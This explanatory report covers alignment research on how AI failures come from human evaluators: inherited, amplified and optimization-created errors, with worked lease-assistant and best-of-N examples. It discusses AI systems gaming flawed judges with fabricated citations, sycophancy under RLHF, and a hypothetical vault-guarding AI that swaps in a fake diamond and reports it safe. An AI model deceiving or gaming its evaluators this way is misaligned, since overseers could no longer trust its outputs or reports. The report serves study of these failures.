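# Failures an AI inherits from its human evaluators and failures created by optimizing against them

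## How human judgment trains an AI, and when "a human would fail too" is offered as a defence

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then use human judgment to adjust it until people prefer its answers. That judgment can be wrong because people misread, get tired, skip pages and mistake a confident tone for knowledge.

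An AI that learns from people can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can repeat their mistakes. Training can also find answers that people wrongly approve, including some that no person would have thought to write, and teach the model to give them. The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, because a fix for one problem may do nothing for the other. It also matters because people sometimes excuse an AI's error by pointing out that a human would have made it too.

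Suppose a law firm uses an AI assistant to answer questions about long documents, and a client with a 300-page lease wants to know whether it can leave early. Page 12 allows this on six months' notice, but a schedule on page 240 withdraws that right for the first five years. To improve the assistant, its developer pays evaluators, people whose ratings or comparisons train an AI or decide among its outputs. Each evaluator has ten minutes per answer, which is long enough to see that an answer is clear and quotes page 12 correctly, but far too short to read the lease.

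### Copying what people write

The simplest way to learn from people is to copy them, and a language model starts this way. The developer shows it a huge amount of text and adjusts it, passage by passage, to give a higher probability to the word that came next. The text no longer comes only from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

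Imitation continues after this stage, with better examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers they thought requests deserved. It then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered some 13,000 prompts.

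In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that most machine learning already worked like this, though few people described it that way. A system that recognises objects in photographs copies the people who labelled the photographs, and a translation system copies translators. If the lawyers who write demonstrations for the lease assistant skim and answer from page 12, a good copy of them will do the same about as often.

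Copying is attractive for safety reasons. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. It "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to seize power unless its user would.

Christiano thought the guarantee weaker than it looks, because it applies only to an exact copy and real systems copy inexactly. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can fail exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person sometimes fails but never succeeds slowly, which is what anyone would want the robot to do.

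Researchers still disagree about how much safer imitation makes an AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) give reasons for rejecting six arguments that an advanced AI trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Their conclusion is limited to that threat, and an AI that doesn't pose it can still copy ordinary human mistakes, such as a hurried lawyer missing page 240.

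### Training for what people approve

The other route asks people to judge answers instead of writing them, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number called a reward for each attempt at a task and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but an answer about a lease comes with no score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the score with a human overseer, who watched pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and said which was better. The program tried to behave in ways the overseer would prefer while asking for as few comparisons as possible. The early uses were simulated robots and Atari games. InstructGPT applied the method to a broad range of written requests, in three steps after the demonstrations.

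The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Developers prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, people score inconsistently, and it is easier to ask them which of two answers is better.

**The reward model.** Asking a person about every attempt would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model to predict what the evaluators would prefer. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that an evaluator picks the first over the second:

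$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that an evaluator is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the evaluator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

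In the InstructGPT work, evaluators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the evaluators they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of new evaluators 70% of the time, so they predicted an evaluator's choices roughly as well as another evaluator could. These figures measure only agreement, which can be high even if every evaluator stops reading at page 12.

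**Training against the reward model.** The developer now lets the language model answer a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case, with no human looking on. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did not let the score rule alone. Leaving aside an extra term that protects the model's general skills, they maximized the average of

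$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base policy, the model's distribution of outputs before anyone optimizes it for approval, and $\pi$ is the model in training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the base policy. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the base policy loses $2.3\beta$ points, so its reward must be at least that much higher to make up for the penalty. The constant $\beta$ helps set the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes outputs toward high scores and away from the base policy. A small $\beta$ lets the model drift far. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimization, in which a model finds answers that score well with the reward model without being any better.

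The method worked. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. On tasks like the lease assistant's, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the share of answers with invented information fell from 41% to 21%. But an evaluator could compare the answer with the whole source, because GPT-3 could take in only a few pages at once.

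Other features of the set-up could make evaluators' preferences differ from what users needed. Most of the requests came from other people, so evaluators had to guess what the sender meant. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first when it collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, because the researchers said those were what they really cared about.

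Developers have since changed the method, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that "RLHF" has become a loose name for several overlapping methods. One common variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains the underlying idea, that the change in an answer's probability relative to the starting model can serve as the reward. Frontier developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic, for example, pays workers for what it calls preference selection, as well as for safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

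### Best-of-N, the simplest case

A developer can optimize for approval without retraining the model. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers from the base policy, scores each one, and shows the user the highest-scoring answer. When N is one, the user gets an ordinary answer from the base policy. Raising N increases the optimization pressure and changes nothing else, which makes the procedure easy to reason about.

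Suppose the lease assistant generates sixteen answers. Thirteen quote page 12 and say yes, two are vague, and one mentions the schedule on page 240 in a long, awkward paragraph that ends by advising the client to wait. A reward model trained on ten-minute readings has no particular basis for favouring that last answer, and may mark it down for its length and awkwardness. The client receives the most polished of the thirteen wrong answers. The base policy was usually wrong here, but it gave the right answer once in sixteen tries, and selection removed that answer.

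Best-of-N can only pick from answers the base policy produces. In reinforcement learning, each round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have already shifted, so answers that were once very rare can become routine. Best-of-N can also be combined with further training. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model drafted N revisions of an answer in response to written criticism, a scoring function picked the revision that best incorporated the criticism, and the researchers then trained a model to imitate the selected revisions. Anything the scoring function wrongly favours therefore goes into the training examples.

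### The same people as authors and as judges

People write text for the model to copy, and they score what the model produces. At OpenAI, the same team of about 40 people wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and carried out the main evaluations of the finished models.

An AI trained on a person's writing inherits the mistakes she makes, while an AI trained on her judgments inherits the mistakes she accepts, which may include many she would never make herself. A careful lawyer would not invent a clause number, but with ten minutes and a stack of answers to review, she may well approve one that cites a nonexistent clause because she has no time to look it up. An exact copy of her would be as trustworthy as she is, but a system that maximizes her approval may not be, because the outcome depends on what it can get past her.

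Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* argues that approval seems the safer training target for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and imitation the safer one for very strong systems, which can copy a person well. Practical systems are likely to be strong in some respects and weak in others, so one might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

### Proposals, counterexamples and the human-parity defence

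Alignment researchers have to judge training methods for systems that nobody has built yet, so they cannot always run experiments. Christiano works around this on paper, alternating between thinking of a training method and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents this procedure as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker".

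The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the method might fail. The builder says what the method ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes something bad that it could produce instead. The builder may then object that the breaker's world is incoherent, or that training would produce the good result. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

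One convincing story of how a proposal could fail is enough to reject it, even if the story is unlikely. The rule is this strict for fear that a method that works on AI of about human ability will break down soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to devise another.

The report's opening round concerns an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them. One such plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The builder therefore proposes training the system to answer questions about what is really in the room, using only easy cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will stay honest in hard ones. The breaker replies that the system could instead learn to say whatever a person watching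 the footage would believe. That answer is always right in the easy cases, so training cannot distinguish this system from an honest one. If people ever label a case wrongly, training will favour the system that reproduces their mistake.

Christiano and colleagues count an error as a win for the breaker only if the system understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and the system knows the answer is wrong. If the fake diamond also fools the AI, its wrong answer is a mistake but not a counterexample.

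The lease example can also be a round between the builder and the breaker. The builder proposes RLHF with evaluators who have ten minutes. The breaker describes an assistant that has processed all 300 pages, including the schedule, but still answers from page 12 because evaluators preferred short, confident answers when comparing responses.

At this point the builder can accept the failure story but argue that a person would have failed as badly, so the failure does not count against the proposal. In its strict form, this argument depends on whether the AI did worse than an emulated human, a hypothetical exact simulation of a person. The literature has no fixed term for this reply, so this report calls it the human-parity defence.

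## Inherited, amplified and created failures, and two tests that tell them apart

The human-parity defence depends on where an error came from. Suppose the lease assistant answers from page 12 because the lawyers it copied tend to skim long documents. A lawyer in its place would often have given the same wrong answer. But if it answers from page 12 because hurried evaluators kept preferring short answers based on that page, a lawyer with time to read the lease might well have reached page 240. The client gets the same bad advice either way, and nobody can tell from the advice alone what caused it.

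### Wrong verdicts and wrong outputs

An evaluator makes an error when she accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one, and the AI fails when it gives a wrong output. Either can happen without the other. An evaluator who would accept any plausible clause number does no harm as long as no answer contains a made-up one. An assistant that copies lawyers can misread a date even though no evaluator approved the mistake, and an evaluator who saw it might have caught it.

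Training for approval connects the two. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, a reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't always what is good, and training can exploit the difference. The difference can be large. The same review cites 2022 research in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

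A verdict can be wrong only if the question has a correct answer. Whether the lease lets the client leave early is such a question. There may be no correct answer to which of two farewell speeches is more moving, and if there isn't, an evaluator who prefers one has not made an error in this sense.

### Three kinds of failure

An inherited failure is an error that an AI makes because the people it learned from make it, and at roughly the same rate. If lawyers confuse the date for giving notice with the date for moving out in 2% of their answers, and a system trained on those answers does so about 2% of the time, it has inherited the error. If the system confused the dates half the time, it would still have learned the error from lawyers, but something else would have to explain the higher rate.

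An amplified failure is an error that the starting model already makes and that becomes more frequent when training optimizes for the approval of evaluators who favour it. The usual example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses it in these terms. People flatter one another, so the behaviour already appears in the text used to train the starting model.

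An optimization-created failure, or created failure, is an output that is rare or absent in ordinary human work and appears because training or selection favored something evaluators wrongly approve. A nonexistent clause number in the format of a real citation would qualify if lawyers almost never invent clauses and evaluators almost never look them up. Optimization creates the output, but the evaluators' tendency to accept it already existed.

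The line between amplified and created failures is blurred because "rare" has no exact threshold. If an assistant uses a trick every day that one lawyer in ten thousand would use, the failure could be classed as either amplified or created.

### Errors that come from the learning process

Some errors come neither from the people an AI copied nor from the people who judged it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on how machine vision breaks, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that involved no human judgment. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 and many dimensions instead of three, and every training label was correct. After a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But it had put the boundary in the wrong place in most directions, so it would assign some points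 on one sphere to the other. A person would have noticed long before the millionth example that every point lies at one of two distances from the centre.

Reward models pick up errors in a similar way. They learn from a limited number of comparisons, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that they commonly learn spurious correlations. Suppose the lease evaluators preferred accurate answers, and the accurate answers in their comparisons happened to be longer. The reward model may learn to reward length. Training against it then produces padded answers, which the evaluators would dislike if they saw them. Optimization brought out the padding, but no evaluator wrongly approved it, so it doesn't meet the definition of a created failure. Showing the padded answers to the evaluators would reveal that the error is in the reward model's copy of their judgment.

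Christiano separated these sources of trouble while working on what he called security amplification, the problem of using a system that people can break to build one that is harder to break. He thought the natural measure of security was how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, rather than the share of inputs that do. If finding a bad input takes an astronomical amount of work, nobody will come across one in practice, however many exist.

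By that measure, people are fairly secure in ordinary life but much less secure under attack. Trickery, threats or a fault in the software that collects their verdicts can make them judge very badly. Christiano expected an AI trained to imitate people to inherit these weaknesses, since an input that makes a person behave badly would do the same to a competent imitator. He also thought that an aggressive search for a person's approval would probably lead to unreasonable outputs that the person approves for bad reasons. He warned that even if researchers removed every weakness inherited from the human, those introduced by the learning process would remain.

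Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the UK's AI Security Institute, make a similar division in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They examine what could go wrong if AI agents did much of the research on AI safety. They argue that agents trained on flawed human supervision will make systematic mistakes, and that optimizing for reviewers' approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents will also make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which lets the model read the file name and learn that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might never think to look for it, although it is easy to fix.

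An AI that imitates a person and one trained for her approval may be equally able to exploit a weakness, but only the second is under pressure to do so. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, rates how likely a main AI system is to exploit the helper systems that train or check it. It rates the main system's ability to do this as medium for both imitation learning and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, but its incentive as low for imitation and high for reinforcement learning. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they match Christiano's reasoning.

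### The replacement test and the pressure test

No standard procedure exists for sorting failures into these kinds. The two tests that follow are this report's own synthesis of the ideas above.

In the replacement test, a person does the AI's task. She has the same knowledge as the AI but was not trained on this evaluator's approval. If she fails in the same way about as often, the failure looks inherited.

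In the pressure test, the developer keeps the evaluator fixed and increases the optimization pressure by raising N in best-of-N or reducing the penalty for drifting from the base policy. At each step, someone better informed than the evaluator, such as a lawyer who has read the whole lease, has to count how often the failure occurs, because the evaluator would miss many of the failures that matter.

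Let $h$ be the share of tasks on which the person fails in a given way, and $a(\lambda)$ the AI's share at optimization pressure $\lambda$, so $a(0)$ is the base policy's share. The replacement test compares $a(\lambda)$ with $h$, and the pressure test tracks how $a(\lambda)$ changes as $\lambda$ grows. The last column of the table gives invented rates for four mistakes the lease assistant might make: confusing two dates, stopping at page 12, citing a nonexistent clause and garbling long clause numbers.

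| Kind of failure | Replacement test: does the person fail about as often? | Pressure test: does the failure become more frequent? | Person / base policy / heavily optimized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Yes | No | 2% / 2% / 2% |
| Amplified | Yes before optimization, no after it | Yes, starting from roughly the human rate | 20% / 20% / 70% |
| Created | No, she rarely or never does it | Yes, starting from almost nothing | 0% / 0.1% / 15% |
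| Learning-process error | Usually not | Only if the error is in whatever sets the score, such as the reward model | 0% / 3% / 3% |

An inherited failure can also become rarer under optimization pressure, if evaluators notice it and mark it down. The replacement test can't separate created failures from errors of the learning process, because the person commits neither. The pressure test often can. When it can't, as with the padded answers, the evaluator's reaction to the output shows which kind of failure it is.

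The results depend on how an investigator sets up the tests. "The same knowledge" means what the AI had when it did the work. The lease assistant processed all 300 pages, so the lawyer who replaces it gets time to read them. Giving the lawyer only the ten minutes that the people judging the answers had would make the failure look inherited when it may have come from the judging.

The choice of questions also matters. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges the points that decide the argument. It distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, which people ordinarily receive, from the induced distribution, which reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to debate well. People could be wrong on only a tiny share of natural questions while trained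 debaters steer nearly every debate into that share. The replacement test can therefore give different results on the two distributions, so an investigator needs to run it on both. Developers can observe the induced questions by watching the trained system, but they may not know what the natural distribution looks like.

Keeping the evaluator fixed is hard. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce so much research that reviewers will feel pressed to hurry. Failures would then rise even if training pushed no harder toward approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) guarded against this by checking that its evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the model after training as before.

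A flat line in the pressure test can also mislead. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when developers correct a reward model for one bias, such as a bias toward long answers, the optimization pressure moves to a correlated trait, such as a confident tone. An investigator who measured only length would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. The paper recommends measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together on the outputs of a model under optimization, using at least two different starting models.

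### An imitator that fails where people fail

Suppose some phrase makes people lose their judgment whenever they read it, and an AI copies people well enough to lose its judgment too. Christiano used a case like this, with "not playing solitaire" as the phrase. The failure is inherited. Under the replacement test, the person fails just as the AI does, and there is no optimization pressure to raise because nobody trained the AI for approval.

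If the phrase almost never occurs in ordinary writing, though, an attacker may have searched for it. In that case the AI's reaction is still inherited, but the phrase turned up because of the search.

Experiments on vision come close to this case. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used image classifiers to find small changes that would make a photograph of one animal look like another. Some classifiers were ordinary, and others had gone through adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images to confuse the network and teach it to answer correctly anyway. The researchers capped the total change at 30, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. They showed the altered pictures to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of nine kinds of animal.

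Changes to photographs found using an ordinary classifier barely affected people's answers, and random changes of the same size had no effect. But with changes found using an adversarially trained classifier, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the changes were optimized toward a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

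By the replacement test, the adversarially trained classifier shares its mistake with people. The match is only approximate, because people needed a change roughly twice as large to be equally confused. However, hardly anyone would come across such a picture by accident, and random changes would not have produced one. Also, if nearly everybody sees a cat in the altered picture, calling it a cat may not be a mistake. The experiment counted any answer other than the original animal as an error, which is a sensible rule for measuring how far people's answers can be shifted but a debatable one for deciding what a picture shows.

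On other pictures, classifiers and people answer differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained classifiers and searched an image generator for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, with one labelling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and had 60 people choose between the two labels. On pictures designed to make a classifier disagree with another, its answers matched an individual person's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. The majority view of the other participants matched that person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. A person in the classifier's place would therefore usually have answered as other people did, so by the replacement test the classifiers did not inherit these failures. The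 failures don't fit the definition of created ones either, because the classifiers were not giving these answers to win over an evaluator who wrongly approved them. That leaves the learning process as the source.

Researchers have long disputed how much such errors matter in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's research programme, predicted in 2018 that systems trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network, would keep what he called squiggles, inputs that look typical but that the system labels wrongly. He doubted that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* took the animal pictures as a clue in Christiano's favour. The newer result favours Yudkowsky's view, at least for current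 classifiers. Reznik and colleagues also tested the pictures on 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that had not been used to make them. These agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap is smaller than the one for the classifiers the search had targeted. The largest of the four targeted classifiers has just under 200 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the result doesn't show whether far larger ones would close the gap.

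### A student who writes for the examiner

A student learns from her marks that an examiner rewards confident openings and never checks quotations. By her final year, she quotes from memory and fills in any wording she can't remember. An AI trained on the same examiner's marks does the same. Somebody defends the AI by pointing out that a human made the same mistake.

The student who knows her examiner also misquotes, but the replacement test excludes her because she has been through the same training as the AI. The right stand-in is an equally well-read student who has never seen this examiner's marks. If that student quotes accurately, the AI's failure isn't inherited. In the pressure test, both the AI and the student who knows her examiner misquote more with every further term of marked essays. People optimize for approval too, so human errors can also come from optimization.

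A second AI learns only by copying essays that students wrote for this examiner, and nobody scores its work. It misquotes about as often as the students do, and there is no approval signal to strengthen. The students can serve as the replacement, since the rule excludes only people trained on the approval that shaped the AI, and this AI was not trained on approval. The AI inherited its failure, although the students developed theirs by optimizing for the examiner's approval. Language models may inherit failures in the same way from much of the text they learn from. People write advertisements, headlines and exam answers to win somebody's approval, and a model that imitates them may pick up the resulting habits without ever having been rewarded for them.

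### The vault

The AI that guards a diamond has two parts that can fail in different ways. The planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and the reporter answers questions about what is really in the room.

Christiano and colleagues call an honest reporter a direct translator, because it translates the AI's own information about the diamond's location into human terms. A human simulator instead says whatever a person watching the footage would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for methods of getting an honest reporter, compares the two on a pair of worlds with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one, but in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, the human simulator answers yes for both worlds, while the direct translator answers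 yes for the first and no for the second.

Mistakes in the training labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues think some mistakes are tolerable if training already tends to produce the honest reporter. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, a labelling error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

If the planner chooses a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the human simulator reports that all is well. A person watching the footage would also say that the diamond is there. Her mistake is an ordinary human one, and the reporter makes it as often as she would. Considered apart from the planner, the reporter has inherited its failure.

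The system as a whole had more information than she did, since it could hardly have predicted what the camera would show after the swap without some representation of the swap. So the person who replaces the system must also know that the plan puts a fake on the pedestal. A guard who knew that and wanted to keep the diamond would not, as the AI did, carry out the plan and then announce that the diamond was safe.

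The pressure test keeps the cameras and the people watching the footage the same while the planner considers more and more sequences of actions. If it considers only a few simple ones, such as locking the door or sounding an alarm, it probably won't find one that fakes the footage. The more sequences it considers, the more likely it is to find one that does, and a faked picture of a safe diamond looks as good to the watchers as a real one. The watchers' weakness stays the same throughout. People who guard real vaults seldom encounter a perfect replica in front of a working camera, so trusting the footage would rarely have caused them a loss. The belief that the diamond is safe is a human error, but the planner's search produced the situation that caused it. The loss of the diamond is therefore a created failure, even though the footage would also have fooled an exact copy of a person.

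Christiano and colleagues make a related point about manipulation too subtle for its victim to notice. They imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and picks, from all the ten-second advertisements he could show, the one that will lead a viewer to devote himself to paperclips five years later. The viewer can look back and find nothing wrong with his reasoning, but after almost any other advertisement he would have thought the paperclips a bad idea. Such manipulation is rare, they argue, unless someone is choosing actions very carefully, so one might guard against it by asking what the viewer would conclude across many possible worlds that look equally good to him beforehand. This is close to comparing a heavily optimized system with an unoptimized one. The method would need an AI that can work out what would have happened under advertisements nobody showed, and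 they don't know whether a trained system could do that reliably.

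## Why selecting for approval multiplies rare judging errors

The planner in the vault became more likely to fake the footage as it considered more sequences of actions. Best-of-N works the same way, and it is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how quickly a rare mistake in an evaluator's judgment can come to dominate a system's output.

### A judge who is badly wrong about 1% of answers

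Suppose a client asks the lease assistant a hard question, and a judge, either a person or a reward model, ranks the possible answers. The base policy gives a correct answer 60% of the time. Another 39% of its answers are visibly wrong, perhaps because they contradict themselves, and the judge always ranks them below a correct answer. The last 1% are wrong because they cite a clause that doesn't exist, but they use the right format and a confident quotation, and the judge ranks them above every correct answer.

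Under best-of-N, the assistant returns a fabricated clause whenever at least one of its N draws contains one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^N$. It returns a visibly wrong answer only when every draw is visibly wrong, which happens with probability $0.39^N$. Otherwise it returns a correct answer, so the failure rate is

$$F(N) = (1-0.99^N) + 0.39^N$$

| Answers drawn (N) | Visibly wrong | Fabricated clause | Total failures |
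|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1% | 40% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 2.0% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 51 | about 0% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| 100 | about 0% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Selecting from five draws cuts the failure rate from 40% to 5.8%, the lowest rate for any number of draws. After that, hardly any visibly wrong answers are left to remove, and each extra draw adds another chance of a fabricated clause. At 51 draws, the assistant fails slightly more often than it did with no selection.

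The judge is the same in every row, and it prefers a random correct answer to a random wrong one 97.5% of the time. But fabricated clauses rise from 2.5% of the failures at N = 1 to 84% at N = 5 and 99.9% at N = 10. Selection removes the visibly wrong answers, which a hurried lawyer might well have written. If lawyers almost never invent clauses, the failures that replace those answers are created by optimization.

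The result depends on the assumption that the judge prefers a fabricated clause to every correct answer. A judge who merely failed to notice the fabrication would do much less harm, because they would rank fabricated and correct answers equally and pick among them at random. The fabricated share could then never exceed one in 61, or 1.6%, however many answers the assistant drew.

The outcome also depends on which answers the judge ranks highest. Suppose one answer in a hundred is correct and so good that the judge ranks it above the fabricated ones. The chance of returning a fabricated clause then peaks at about 25% with 69 draws and falls below 1% with 500.

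Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the judge's mistake matters only if it changes that order. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a 49% chance each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6 and reward scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a 2% chance and an acceptability of only 0.4, but a flaw in the reward gives it the highest score, 0.64. On ordinary outputs, the reward correlates positively with acceptability. Best-of-5 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because the third output is usually among the 100 samples and its 0.02 lead is enough for it to be chosen.

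Training with a penalty for drift from the base policy does respond to the size of the lead. The optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.02 raises the bad output's odds against the best one by only 22%. With $\beta = 0.005$, it raises them 55-fold, and the bad output becomes more than twice as common as the best one. Under light pressure, a trait spreads if it covaries with the score in the base policy, and a theorem about sycophancy is based on the same idea.

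### Why testing the judge on ordinary answers is not enough

Here, the natural distribution is what the base policy writes, and the optimized distribution is what the client receives after selection. The judge ranks a fabricated clause too highly in only 1% of natural answers, but when it selects the best of N = 100 answers, 63% of the answers delivered contain such a clause.

A developer who checks the judge on 100 natural answers has a 37% chance of seeing no fabricated clause. Best-of-100 samples that many answers for every question, and if one contains a fabricated clause, the client receives that answer. The test therefore has to be much larger than N. To keep fabricated clauses out of more than 99% of delivered answers at N = 100, the base rate must be about one in 10,000. To be 95% sure of that, the developer would have to check about 30,000 natural answers and find no fabricated clauses.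 The checker must also be able to recognize a fabricated clause, which the judge can't.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study the general form of this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They measure a reward model by its average squared error on the base policy's own answers, which developers can reduce by collecting more judgments on those answers. If the lease judge scores correct answers 1, visibly wrong ones 0 and fabricated ones 1.1, this error is only 0.012. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do as well as any method if N is well chosen and the base policy gives good answers often enough, but that it gets worse once N passes a threshold.

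They also prove that any method of choosing among the base policy's answers will, on some tasks, fall short of a better policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error and $C$ grows as the better policy's answers become rarer under the base policy. The reward model was trained on few examples of rare answers, so its scores for them are the least reliable.

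### The most that best-of-N can multiply a failure

Take any type of output and let $p$ be its probability under the base policy. Best-of-N can return that type only if at least one of the N draws belongs to it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns the type}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np$$

This cap holds for every judge, even one an adversary designed. In the lease example, the cap on fabricated clauses is 5% at N = 5, where the true figure is 4.9%, and 10% at N = 10, where the true figure is 9.6%. At N = 100 the cap reaches 100%, which makes it useless.

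*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound on how far the delivered answers can drift from the base policy overall. The usual measure is KL divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. For best-of-N, it is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 at N = 10 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like this. Best-of-1,000 can raise an output's probability from one in a billion to at most one in a million, whereas reinforcement learning can make the same output common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a penalty, reinforcement learning's KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N.

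However, a small drift is not always safe. Wahi notes that a small drift can concentrate probability on an exploit the base policy already comes close to, while a large one can move toward outputs the evaluator judges accurately.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way to optimize that limits the harm in advance (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. Every output it keeps becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, so a type of output with base probability $p$ ends up with probability at most $p/q$.

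With $q = 0.1$, the lease assistant picks at random from the top 10% of its answers. Fabricated clauses make up one percentage point of that and correct answers the other nine, so it fails 10% of the time. With $q = 0.01$ it always fails, because only fabricated clauses are left. With $q = 0.61$ it discards exactly the visibly wrong answers and fails 1.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for best-of-N at the best choice of N. But to choose this value, the developer would have to know that the judge can be trusted to reject the bottom 39% of answers and nothing more.

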